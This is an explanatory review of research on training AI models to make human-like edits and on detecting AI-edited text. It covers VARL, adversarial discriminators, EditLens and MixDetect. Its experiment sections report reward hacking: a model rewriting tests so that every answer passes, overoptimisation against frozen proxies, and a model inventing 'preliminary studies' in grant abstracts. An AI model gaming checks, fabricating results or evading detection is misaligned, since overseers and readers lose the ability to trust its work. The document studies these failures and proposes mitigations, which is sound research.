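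Neither the paper nor its appendices describe asking raters to guess whether a person or a machine made an edit. Machines made all 200 edits, so raters had no human edits to compare them with, and there is no record of what rating human edits would get. The study therefore provides evidence of how far people agree that an edit seems human-like, but not of whether they can tell machine edits from human ones.

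### Eleven rounds of editing

After one round of edits, the classifier judged only 42% of posts appropriate, compared with 72% for the version of the 2024 method trained on appropriateness alone. Ziegenbein and colleagues therefore fed each edited post back to the model until the share stopped rising. After 11 rounds, it had reached 66%.

Meanwhile, the share of edits that passed all three tests fell from 0.669 to 0.375, mostly because more of them failed the fluency test. A measure of how close each post's meaning was to the original also fell, from 0.742 to 0.499. The researchers conclude that repeated editing pushes posts towards "a generic state of appropriateness".

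Three raters compared versions of 100 posts in pairs and chose the one with the better overall quality. The version after 11 rounds ranked first 82% of the time, compared with 9% for the version after one round, 8% for untrained Llama and 1% for the 2024 method. The raters agreed more than in the first study, with a correlation of 0.55 between them.

In each round, the system applied only the edits that the classifiers passed, so the posts that people preferred did not contain the rejected edits. The drop to 0.375 means that the model's suggestions were acceptable less often once it had already edited a post many times. It still made almost 6,000 passing edits over the 11 rounds, or about 27 per post, compared with about five in the first round. The raters preferred posts with many approved edits to posts with a few.

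Those edits could add up to a large change because each round starts from the latest version, and the similarity test compares a sentence only with its previous version. For example, an editor might turn "Only a fool would defend this tax" into "It is hard to defend this tax", then "It is hard to justify this tax", and then "Some people find this tax hard to justify". Each edit is modest, but the author's contempt for the tax's defenders has become a mild report of what some people think. To prevent this, the system would also have to compare the latest version with the original.

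The later versions may have just been easier to read. The perplexity of the finished posts, measured by a general language model, fell from 38.5 to 26.6, which usually means smoother and more predictable prose. The paper's discussion calls this drop a loss of fluency, but its results treat lower perplexity as better. People also don't normally edit in this many rounds. Du and colleagues found that the writers in their collection averaged 1.61 rounds of revision per document.

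So a human-likeness score for single edits poorly predicts which finished text readers will prefer. A model trained on the raters' choices would probably learn to rewrite more, while one trained on the classifiers learns to keep each edit small. Preferences also depend on who is judging and what they are asked to do. In the 2024 study, Ziegenbein and colleagues asked 15 people to act as moderators and choose the version better suited to a debate. Rewrites by the model trained on appropriateness alone ranked first for 45% of posts and human rewrites for 20%, although the model kept hardly any of the original wording. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, by contrast, professional writers mostly preferred other professionals' edits to a model's.

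Moderators had no stake in the original posts. One model in the 2024 study turned a post against abortion into a statement that the decision should be left to the mother and other caregivers. A moderator may find the new version more suitable for a debate, but the original poster would find that it argued for the other side. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the reader's view and not the writer's, and they defend the choice by arguing that inappropriate posts may harm readers.

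The writers' own judgments might not match the classifiers' either. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao et al., 2026) studied people who edited AI-generated text to match their own style. Participants often felt the result represented them, although software could still detect the AI's style in it.

### Tone policing and the author's choice

Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that others could use their system for censorship or "tone policing", objecting to how someone speaks instead of answering what they say. Passionate or culturally specific ways of arguing could disappear, which might most affect marginalised groups whose style differs from the norms in the training data. They also point out that someone could reverse the reward and train a model to make posts more offensive.

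The choice of human edits adds to the first risk. If encyclopedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts define what a typical edit looks like, a model may learn to treat an angry forum post as a draft of something more formal. The researchers' taxonomy counts emotions as toxic when they are deceptive or so intense that they discourage critical thought. But a classifier has to identify when emotion is too intense, and an angry post about an injustice may be intense for good reason.

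Their main safeguard is to let the post's author accept, reject or modify each suggestion. The system can rewrite posts automatically, but they advise against using it that way. In discussing the 2024 system, L3S, a research centre in Hannover with which Wachsmuth is affiliated, asked whether a platform may rephrase a post without the author's consent. Separate suggestions avoid that problem as long as the author can refuse them and still publish the post. The author would have much less choice if the platform rejected the post until they had accepted enough edits.

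No authors took part in either of the 2026 rating studies, so we don't know how many of the suggestions they would accept. No one tested whether human-like edits are quicker to check than a full rewrite, either. Acceptance rates and checking times would be the most direct measures of reviewer acceptance and ease of inspection.

The safeguard is also hard to combine with the version that raters liked best. An author can reasonably review eight suggested edits to a short post, but after 11 rounds there may be dozens, and many of the later ones change wording that earlier ones introduced. If the author rejects an edit from the second round, a later edit to the same phrase may no longer apply. The author could review each round before the next one begins, but nobody has tested whether posts would still improve as much if authors rejected some edits along the way.

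## Training a model against a classifier that separates human from machine output

The classifiers for online arguments check each edit against requirements that researchers fixed in advance. A classifier can instead learn how a model's outputs differ from people's, and the model can be rewarded for reducing those differences. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of this approach called Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL).

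VARL trains two models together. The generator attempts a task such as fixing a bug. The discriminator receives a mix of the generator's answers and example answers, called demonstrations, and estimates the probability that each answer is a demonstration. In the bug-fixing experiment, people wrote the demonstrations, so the discriminator estimated the probability that a person wrote each answer. The generator gets a higher reward when its answers receive higher estimates, and the discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest answers.

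### The reward and the ideal discriminator

The reward for an answer is a product:

reward = C × D(φ(y), x)

Here x is the request and y is the generator's answer. C is 1 if the answer passes an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, and 0 if it fails. D is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, and φ(y) is the part or description of the answer that the discriminator receives. A fix that passes the check with an estimate of 0.75 earns 0.75, and a fix that fails earns 0 even if it looks human.

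It's possible to work out what a perfect discriminator would do. Take some kind of answer, such as a small fix, and let h be the share of human answers of that kind and m the share of the model's answers. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and model answers, as it does in VARL, it looks for the D that maximises

h × log D + m × log(1 − D)

The first term favours a high D for human answers and the second a low D for the model's. The slope of the whole expression is h/D − m/(1 − D), which is zero when

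D = h ÷ (h + m)

The ideal score is therefore the human frequency divided by the human and model frequencies together.

Suppose people make small fixes 90% of the time and rewrite the program 10% of the time, while the model makes small fixes 30% of the time and rewrites 70% of the time. Among 100 human answers and 100 model answers there are 120 small fixes, of which people wrote 90, so a small fix scores 90/120, or 0.75. There are 80 rewrites, of which people wrote 10, so a rewrite scores 0.125. If all its fixes work, the model earns an average of 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.3125. Small fixes pay better, so training makes them more common, and the scores change as it does:

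| Model's small fixes | Score for a small fix | Score for a rewrite | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 90%, the same as people | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Training is meant to end when the model matches people, at which point every score is 0.5 and the discriminator can only guess. A model that goes further and never rewrites anything scores slightly lower, and a rewrite would then score the full 1.0 because only people would still be making them. This is the main difference from a reward for minimal edits, which would keep rewarding the model for making its changes smaller.

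Damani and colleagues show that, with an ideal discriminator, the average score depends only on how far apart the two sets of frequencies are:

average score = 0.5 − Δ/4, where Δ is the sum of (h − m)² ÷ (h + m) over all kinds of answer

Statisticians call Δ the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. In the first row of the table, Δ is 0.36/1.2 + 0.36/0.8 = 0.75, which again gives 0.3125.

Using D itself as the reward avoids a problem with the log-odds, log(D ÷ (1 − D)), which earlier adversarial methods often used. The log-odds are negative whenever D is below 0.5, so a working rewrite with a score of 0.125 would get about −1.95, less than the 0 for a fix that fails. The model could then do better by breaking the program. Using D also keeps every reward between 0 and 1, which makes training steadier.

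Damani and colleagues write that multiplying the two parts puts correctness first. A wrong answer does get no reward, but the model can still increase its average reward by giving up some accuracy. If a small fix works 40% of the time and a rewrite works 90% of the time, at the first row's scores the small fix gets 0.30 on average and the rewrite 0.11. This incentive weakens as the scores approach 0.5, and VARL's final accuracy in the bug-fixing experiment was about the same as that of a model rewarded only for passing tests.

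### Keeping the two models in balance

Real discriminators only approximate the ideal one, and VARL deliberately limits how accurate its discriminator becomes. If the discriminator could always tell the two sources apart, all the generator's answers would score near zero, and the generator couldn't learn which were closer to the target. VARL therefore stops updating the discriminator whenever it classifies at least 80% of the latest batch correctly. In the example above, the ideal discriminator would classify every small fix as human and every rewrite as machine-made, and would be right exactly 80% of the time.

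The discriminator also trains only on model answers that pass the check. Otherwise it could learn to identify the model's answers by their mistakes, which the reward already penalizes. Half of the model answers in each batch are recent and half come from throughout training, so that the model can't return to old patterns that the discriminator no longer detects.

A score of 0.5 shows only that one discriminator, given certain information, can no longer tell human from machine output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a limited discriminator may find no difference either because the two distributions are close or because it is too weak to detect the gap. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) similarly concludes that training can appear successful in GANs, the image-generating systems that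 made this kind of training popular, while the model's outputs remain far from the target.

### Choosing what the discriminator compares

The function φ, called a feature map, determines what information the discriminator receives. For bug fixes, Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the problem, the faulty program and the complete fixed program, but removed the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The human fixes came without any reasoning, so leaving it in would have let the discriminator identify the model's fixes every time.

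For short stories, the researchers gave the discriminator much less information. It received only a description of each story, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, under five headings: plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality. When the researchers gave it the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length. The generator's stories swung between long and short during training, and the story-quality reward ended up lower than with the descriptions.

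The discriminator correctly detected a difference in length between the two sets of stories, but this was not the difference the researchers wanted to remove. Choosing a feature map means deciding which resemblances matter, and someone has to do this before training starts.

The map also creates blind spots, because the model can differ from people in any way the map leaves out. The conformity test for argument edits has one, since its input contains no words. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, reduce each answer to eight numbers: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions, and length. They show that their discriminator does no better than chance once the averages of these numbers, of their squares and of their pairwise products match those of the demonstrations. Two sets of answers could meet that condition and still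 read quite differently.

A discriminator with a wide map may reward the model for copying trivial habits, while one with a narrow map can miss something a reviewer would notice at once. The full-program map in the bug-fixing experiment is wide, but a fixed program is mostly identical to the faulty one, so it has less room for irrelevant differences than a whole story does.

### Bug fixes the size of a person's

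The bug-fixing experiment is the closest to editing. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 22,000 faulty Python programs with human fixes, and tested it on 500 programs for different problems. They measured the size of each fix by counting the tokens it inserted or deleted.

VARL raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65%, and the sizes of its fixes closely followed those of the human fixes. A model rewarded only for passing the tests was about as accurate but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Supervised fine-tuning on the human fixes produced small edits but little gain in accuracy, as did using the discriminator's score as the whole reward, with no tests. Models evidently learn how large an edit should be from examples more easily than they learn how to make it work.

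One published example is a program with two mistakes. The programmer wrote `^` for powers, although Python uses `**`, and stored the result of `.sort()`, which sorts a list in place and returns nothing. The fine-tuned model corrected the powers but left the sorting mistake, so the program still failed. The model trained only on tests discarded the program and wrote a new function with a different formula, which was also wrong. VARL's model corrected both mistakes and left the rest of the logic unchanged.

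Zhu and colleagues also got small repairs, by rewarding low edit distance with no human examples. The advantage of a discriminator is that it can learn to favor small edits without an explicit reward for size, and it might also learn other human habits, such as where people put a new line or whether they keep an awkward variable name. But for bug fixes, Damani and colleagues measured no aspect of style other than size, and they did not compare VARL with a simple penalty for large edits. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the discriminator taught the model anything that such a penalty would not have.

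The fixes come from *RunBugRun* (Prenner and Robbes, 2023), a collection of about 450,000 faulty programming contest entries in eight languages, each paired with a version that passes the tests. Most are short solutions to a single puzzle, and Prenner and Robbes describe them as very different from large software projects. A contest entry has to produce the right output, but it does not have to follow a project's conventions or make sense to later maintainers. "Human-like" here therefore means resembling a contestant's correction to a contest entry.

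### Stories that stay closer to people's

The story experiment involves writing from scratch, but it tests whether a discriminator can limit the drift in style that appears when a model trains hard on a single measure of quality. Damani and colleagues used 25,000 prompts from Reddit, each with a popular story a user wrote in reply. Software tests can't check stories, so Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether the model's story was better than the human one. GPT-5.5 made the comparison in the final evaluation, with different instructions.

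VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Training on Gemini's preference alone produced a slightly higher win rate but less varied stories. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other methods. The mix of stories from VARL was much closer to the human mix.

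GPT-5.5 also labelled the tone, pacing and other features behind these figures. Several of these features overlap with the descriptions that the discriminator received in training, so the figures partly measure whether VARL matched its training criteria. No human readers judged the stories.

### Cheating when the test is flawed

In the third experiment, the model could pass the check without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to measure cheating exactly. The model receives a few numbers and has to combine them with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, one solution is 54 ÷ 2 + 29. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test, and it can change the test so that every answer passes. Researchers can detect this by running the answer against the original test, which the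 model cannot alter.

Damani and colleagues count an answer as cheating if it passes the returned test but fails the original one. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on demonstrations and then applied reinforcement learning. When only the returned test determined the reward, the model ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Adding a standard penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model did not help at any of the strengths they tried. With VARL, the model cheated 1% of the time, and the share of problems it really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

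These demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, rather than from people, and 10% of them cheated. Resemblance to mostly good examples, not to humans, curbed cheating in the trained model. A discriminator learns what counts as human only from the examples its trainers label that way, and it would have pulled the model towards bad examples just as well if most of the examples had been bad.

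The training run fits this explanation. Cheating began to spread after about 30 steps and then declined. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the model had written the answer. If 96% of the model's answers and 10% of the demonstrations involve cheating, the discriminator's ideal score for a cheating answer is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.96), or about 0.09.

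The same formula doesn't explain why the rate fell to 1%. Under it, a model that cheats less often than the demonstrations should get high scores for cheating, which should push the rate back up towards 10%. Either the real discriminator was far from ideal, or the model changed the test in a way that looked unlike o4-mini's. The result was better than faithful imitation would have produced, but developers can't rely on such errors to reduce cheating.

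The baselines' training encouraged cheating unusually strongly, which matters when interpreting the 96% figure. Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of eight models learned to cheat on this task when they went straight into reinforcement learning, although one of the two was the model Damani and colleagues used, which cheated at a rate of about 60%. Fine-tuning on data in which just 1.2% of examples showed cheating led several of the others to cheat. In the VARL experiment, the share of demonstrations that showed cheating was eight times as high.

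Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, used the same task with a similar method, RAL, which drops the tests and rewards the model only with the discriminator's score. Their demonstrations came from GPT-5.5 and included no cheating, and they saw little tampering with the tests. With a large enough discriminator, their model solved slightly more problems than one trained on the tests (88% against 86%). Although the reward doesn't check correctness, arithmetic answers leave little room for style, so almost the only way to make a wrong answer look like the demonstrations is to correct it.

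### Pushing a human-likeness score too far

A discriminator's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. When a model is trained hard on a proxy, the score tends to keep rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained against one scoring model and tracked the score from a second, which they treated as the true measure. The second score rose to a peak, whose height they could predict from the size of the first model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also describe real performance levelling off or falling after a certain amount of optimisation, and add that the outcome depends on how much human or other preference data went into the proxy.

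Human-likeness scores have a version of this problem. Suppose the developers in the earlier example had trained the discriminator once and then frozen it, so that small fixes always scored 0.75 and rewrites always scored 0.125. A model that made only small fixes would average 0.75, which is higher than the 0.69 that people, or a model that matched them, would average.

Wiliński and colleagues observed almost exactly this. Their demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, and their initial discriminator gave longer answers higher scores. When they kept it frozen during training, the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, meaning that a random demonstration outscored a random answer from the model less than 8% of the time. A separate AI judge preferred the trained model to its original version in 58% of decided comparisons,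 against 86% for a model trained with a discriminator that kept updating. In that second run, the answers stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC near 0.54.

A more capable judge doesn't remove the risk if it never changes. Bou and colleagues rewarded a model whenever Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook its research abstract for a real one. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were biomedical and showed it one each time. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, an ecology topic. With a discriminator that kept learning, the model moved to biomedical topics and kept its variety, because such a discriminator soon learns to detect a topic that the model repeats.

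The classifiers that score single edits are also frozen. Their pass marks offer some protection, since an edit gets no extra reward for exceeding them, but a model can still find edits that the classifiers pass by mistake.

Updating the discriminator can make training unstable, because the model's target keeps changing. Damani and colleagues name instability as a main limitation and say they reduced it without eliminating it. In the experiments by Bou and colleagues, the reward followed a sawtooth pattern, rising when the model found a new way to pass and falling when the discriminator learned to detect it. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports that, in a system that plays chords along with a musician, updating the discriminator discourages unrealistic shortcuts but makes training less stable. Even an updated discriminator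 corrects only what its feature map lets it detect.

### Would anyone else be fooled?

Damani and colleagues judged VARL's outputs with software tests, edit distance and GPT-5.5, but not with an independent AI detector or human reviewers. The bug fixes are therefore known to be human-like only in size. We don't know whether a judge outside the training process could tell them from human fixes, and a detector built on other features might still do so easily. We also don't know whether a maintainer would accept more of them than of the larger rewrites, though greater acceptance is arguably the reason for wanting small fixes.

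It is feasible to have outside judges evaluate a model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) used a separate detector, Pangram, and human readers to evaluate models fine-tuned on books. The readers were 28 people trained in creative writing and 516 other college-educated people. When models worked from instructions alone, the more strongly Pangram identified a passage as AI-written, the less readers tended to like it. Fine-tuning greatly weakened that link.

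Bou and colleagues ran the most direct test of adversarial training. They trained a model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from the title alone, using real abstracts as demonstrations. They showed each judge a real and a generated abstract for the same title and asked which was generated, so a judge who guessed would be wrong half the time. The judges were five AI models not used in training, and people who held or were working towards a biomedical PhD.

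| Source of the generated abstract | AI judges wrong | Human experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| Bou and colleagues' model before training | at most 4% | 44% |
| The same model after training | 35% | 55% |

The effect of training carried over only partly to judges that weren't used in training. The AI judges still picked out the generated abstract about two times in three. The human experts did no better than chance, but they hadn't done much better before training either. The margin of error on the 55% is nine points, so some of the rise from 44% may be luck. Software can therefore be fairly good at detecting a generated abstract that experts can't distinguish from a human one.

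These are whole texts. A short edit contains fewer clues to its origin, but a reviewer can compare it with the text it replaces, which no one could do with the abstracts. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on edits from a model trained in this way.

The abstracts also show that a model may learn to invent results when nothing checks its facts. Real grant proposals usually mention early results, so the trained model began to mention them too. In one abstract, on kidney injury, it wrote that "our preliminary studies" found a new treatment to work better in mice than the leading drug candidate. No such studies existed, as the model had only a title to work from. All five AI judges and most of the experts who saw that abstract took it for the real one. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the model and the discriminator real results.

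An editing model could learn to do the same. People who revise an argument often add evidence, so a discriminator trained on their revisions might well give a high score to "Many economists consider the levy difficult to justify", whether or not any do. VARL guards against this in code by giving no reward to a fix that fails its tests. In prose, comparing each new claim with the original text or a source the author supplied could replace those tests.

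## Detecting AI editing from the finished text

Someone who suspects that an AI edited an essay usually has only the essay. Without the earlier draft, they can't count the changed words or check whether each change resembles a human edit. An AI-editing detector instead looks for traces of a model's style in the finished text. A teacher or editor may use its verdict about the text's origin to accuse someone.

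### How EditLens learns to estimate editing

Thai and colleagues trained EditLens on human-written reviews, stories, news and educational web pages that predate ChatGPT. Three models edited these texts using prompts from a list of 303, such as "Make this more formal", and generated new texts to match the human ones. The training set contained 60,000 texts, about 22,000 of them AI-edited.

Each edited text needed a target score for the amount of editing. In one version, the researchers converted the original and the edited text into embeddings, the lists of numbers that also underlie the similarity test for argument edits. They then turned the distance between the two embeddings into a score from 0 to 1:

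- distance of 0.03 or less: score 0
- distance between 0.03 and 0.15: score = (distance − 0.03) ÷ 0.12
- distance of 0.15 or more: score 1

An edit with a distance of 0.06 therefore scores 0.25. The lower limit means tiny corrections still count as human writing. The upper limit is the distance that best separated the heaviest edits from newly generated texts. A second version of the target counts phrases in the edited text that have no close match in the original. It ignores deletions, so a model that only cut sentences would appear to have changed nothing.

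EditLens then learns to predict the score from the edited text alone, without reconstructing the draft. At best, it predicts the average score of all the training texts that look like the one it is given. Suppose 100 texts look alike, and 75 are purely human and score 0, while 25 are AI-edited and score 0.4. The best prediction for each text is the average, 0.1, which is wrong for all 100.

Any detector that sees only the finished text has to give identical sentences the same score, however they were produced. For example, a columnist might write "It is hard to defend this tax" unaided, and a model might produce the same sentence by softening an insult. Like edit distance, the score also reflects the size of a change rather than its effect on the meaning.

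Three people who regularly read both human and AI writing checked the embedding-distance targets. With the originals in front of them, they chose the more heavily edited text in each of 100 pairs of AI-edited texts. Krippendorff's alpha across the three readers and the embedding distance was 0.67, well above chance. The distance is therefore a reasonable measure of how much editing people see when they have the original, though the detector does not have it.

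The prompts also affect what EditLens learns to recognise. Chatbots wrote 274 of the 303 prompts. Six concern grammar and mechanics, compared with 84 about tone and style and 59 about adding detail. Grammar prompts produced less than 2% of the AI-edited training texts. The detector was therefore trained on few examples of proofreading, which is perhaps the kind of AI help that a school or journal is most likely to allow.

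### How accurate it is

On 6,000 test texts, the version of EditLens with phrase-based targets distinguished human writing from AI-edited or AI-generated text with 94.0% accuracy. The version with embedding distances sorted the texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy.

About 69% of the test texts involved AI, so a detector that flagged every text would have been right 69% of the time on the first task. Two older detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, did no better, even after the researchers adjusted their thresholds for the task. GPTZero, a commercial detector, reached 74.7% on the three-way task. AI-edited texts were the hardest class for EditLens.

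The score responds to AI involvement more than to editing in general. One AI edit raised the average score of human-written texts by 0.38 but lowered that of AI-generated texts by 0.05. When people edited AI-generated answers, the score fell in 88.9% of cases. Among nine commands in the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores.

The EditLens paper has four authors, three of whom work for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection. Tests by other researchers therefore deserve extra weight, and they are possible because the company released small versions of the model. Before the release, Pangram wrote in the post *EditLens Accepted Into ICLR 2026* that a small version would have a higher false positive rate and was meant only for research.

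### Scoring individual words

A single score for a whole text cannot tell an author or editor where to look. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, introduce a detector that makes two estimates for each word: the probability that an AI edit affected it, and how substantial the edit was if so. Averaged over a text, these give the scope and intensity of the editing, and

overall amount = scope × intensity

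Multiplying the share of words affected by the intensity of the edit gives 0.12 for both a light polish (60% of the words, intensity 0.2) and a rewrite of one passage (15% of the words, intensity 0.8). An author might welcome the polish and object to the rewrite, but a single score would not distinguish them.

To create training labels, Bao and colleagues aligned each edited text in the EditLens data with its original. Words kept from the original count as unedited. A substituted word gets an intensity based on how much its meaning in context differs from that of the word it replaced, and an inserted word gets the maximum of 1. Deleted words get no label because they aren't in the finished text. So when a model deletes "perhaps" from a student's cautious conclusion, as in the essay about self-driving cars, MixDetect has no word to highlight.

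After training, MixDetect needs only the finished text. Its AUC for telling edited words from unedited ones is 0.885. Its highlighting is therefore useful for directing a reader's attention, but would contain many errors if read as a record of changes.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether the detector's score changes when people revise their own text. They used 86 essays, each with a human revision and an AI-edited version of the same original. The average score was 0.01087 for the originals, 0.01089 for the human revisions, and 0.594 for the AI-edited versions. Every AI-edited version scored higher than both the original and the human revision. Writers who revise similar essays without AI therefore have little reason to expect the revision to raise the score.

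The AI edits in that comparison were probably extensive, since MixDetect's score of 0.594 is far above its scores for light polishing. In a separate set of texts that models had polished, average scores ranged from 0.085 for the lightest polishing to 0.317 for the heaviest. The test with 86 essays shows that the detector can separate human revision from substantial AI rewriting, but it provides little evidence about whether the detector can also distinguish an AI's minor corrections.

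Another limit is that the score for each word depends on the words around it, so a highlighted word is not separate evidence that an AI changed that word. Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional writers improve model-written paragraphs, and the overall score fell in 96.8% of them after the edits. The score fell by an average of 0.309 within the edited passages, but it also fell by 0.106 in passages the writers had left alone.

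### Editing and generation leave different traces

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) tests whether AI-edited text looks like a diluted version of AI-generated text. Three open models each edited about 1,000 human documents from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and collections of paper abstracts, using 31 prompts at three requested levels of change. This produced 273,420 AI-edited texts.

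They described every text with 14 simple features, including sentence length, punctuation and readability. Lexical diversity and entropy separated AI-generated from human writing most reliably. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which is 3/5 for "the tax is the tax". Entropy is higher when a text spreads its word use more evenly over a larger vocabulary. Averaged over eight models, generated texts were about two standard deviations above human ones in lexical diversity and about one above in entropy.

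Edited texts, by contrast, were only slightly more diverse than their originals and had slightly lower entropy. Shortening a text lowered its entropy, while adding detail raised it.

A third feature, lexical density, is the share of words that carry content, unlike "the" or "of". Shan and colleagues call it the strongest sign of editing and report that editing sharply reduced it, but their breakdown by type of edit shows almost no change for grammar correction and a modest rise for the other seven types. These results contradict each other, so the claim about lexical density needs checking before anyone relies on it. The broader finding that editing and generation differ doesn't depend on that claim.

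The researchers then compared a simple classifier based on the 14 features with a small released version of EditLens. The table shows the AUC for each task.

| Task | Style features | EditLens | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited or AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Human or AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Measured by these features, edited text stays close to the human original. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, the simple classifier detects 33.8% of edited texts, while EditLens detects 91.2%. EditLens can use the words themselves, which the features leave out. For example, "notably" appears about 27 times as often in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times as often.

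EditLens is weaker at telling AI-edited text from AI-generated text. With thresholds chosen to separate the three classes, it labelled 27% of the edited texts as fully AI-generated. A teacher who allows AI editing but not AI-written essays could therefore accuse many students who followed the rules.

The detection rate also depends heavily on how much of the text the model changed. Shan and colleagues measured this by normalised edit distance in words. The table uses the threshold at which EditLens best separated human texts from edited ones.

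| Edit distance | Edited texts | Share EditLens detected |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 6,416 | 46.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 25,789 | 88.0% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 96,223 | 96.1% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 141,718 | 98.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 3,274 | 97.5% |

EditLens missed more than half of the lightest edits, but these made up only 2.3% of the collection. More than half of the texts had an edit distance above 0.6, although the researchers had requested changes of 30%, 50% and 70% equally often. Because the models tended to over-edit, detection looks easier than it would be for lighter edits. The prompts also came from the EditLens test set, so they resemble those used to train it.

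Edits from a model trained to make small, local changes would probably be harder to detect, even if its developers never tried to evade detection. Nobody has tested EditLens on such a model's edits, but EditLens's results for light edits suggest this. Making edits human-like in form may therefore also help make their origin indistinguishable, although these are different properties. Rewriting a text can also lower its detector score.

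### Is lightly polished writing a false positive?

Older detectors labeled texts only as human or AI-generated, so they had no correct label for a person's essay that an AI had corrected. *Almost AI, Almost Human* tested twelve detectors from early 2025 on about 14,700 polished texts. Depending on the detector, roughly 10% to 75% of the texts that GPT-4o had minimally polished were labeled AI-generated.

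More polishing by AI didn't always make detectors flag more texts. One detector based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when models were asked to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when they were asked to change 75%. Such detectors give almost no information about how much an AI contributed.

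Detection rates also depended on the AI tool. On average, the detectors flagged 45% of texts minimally polished by Llama 2, an older model, but 25% to 32% of those polished by newer models. Two students who asked for the same small corrections could face different risks of being flagged because one used an older chatbot.

Commercial detectors flagged many of these texts too. After minimal polishing by Llama 2, ZeroGPT flagged 32.3%, Pangram 42.6% and GPTZero 64.7%. But Saha and Feizi had set each detector's threshold where it best separated purely human from purely AI-generated texts, which was only 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.01, Pangram flagged none of the unpolished human texts. It may have detected real traces of AI editing in the polished ones, but Saha and Feizi counted its flags as classifying the texts as AI-generated.

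Flagging a person's essay in which an AI corrected a few commas is a false positive if the question is whether an AI wrote the essay, but correct if the question is whether an AI touched it at all. Saha and Feizi recommended replacing the two labels with several levels of AI involvement, and at least one company, Pangram, has since done so. It now has four categories, including one for light assistance such as spelling and grammar corrections, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

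The new categories help only if the detector can tell them apart. In the test by Shan and colleagues, the small EditLens model put 57.3% of grammar-corrected texts in the edited class and 41.7% in the human class. Enforcing a rule that allowed proofreading but banned heavier editing would require a detector that can separate the two, and this model was trained on few examples of proofreading.

### New models, other tests and second-language writers

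Developers train a detector on text from the models available at the time, so it can perform worse when new models appear. When Pangram released version 3.3 of its commercial detector, which is based on EditLens, it acknowledged that the detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human-written in the preceding weeks. The update was meant to correct this.

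Detectors also make errors when a model imitates a particular writer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested commercial detectors on passages that models had written in the style of 99 authors. Pangram missed 10.1% and GPTZero missed 10.8%. Counting a "mixed" verdict as a detection lowers these figures to 6.1% and 8.8%. The test used whole passages, and short edits would give a detector less text to analyse.

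EditLens did much worse in one independent test. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, ran it on 16 sets of texts, including social media posts in four languages and texts altered to evade detection, and got AUCs from 0.31 to 0.75. The 0.31 was on news, and it means that human texts usually scored higher than machine ones. Shan and colleagues found 0.97, and a gap that large may be partly due to a difference in set-up. Most of the sets also test for generated rather than edited text, but on one that involved small stylistic edits by AI, EditLens's AUC was still only 0.63.

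Quaremba and colleagues' own detector fits a straight boundary between human and machine examples, using a language model's internal activity as it processes each text. Its AUC on those stylistic edits was about 0.90 after training on similar texts, and 0.86 after training only on other kinds of task. Texts with heavier AI editing also tended to lie further towards the machine side, although the detector had trained only on the labels "human" and "machine". This suggests that light editing leaves traces even where EditLens misses them.

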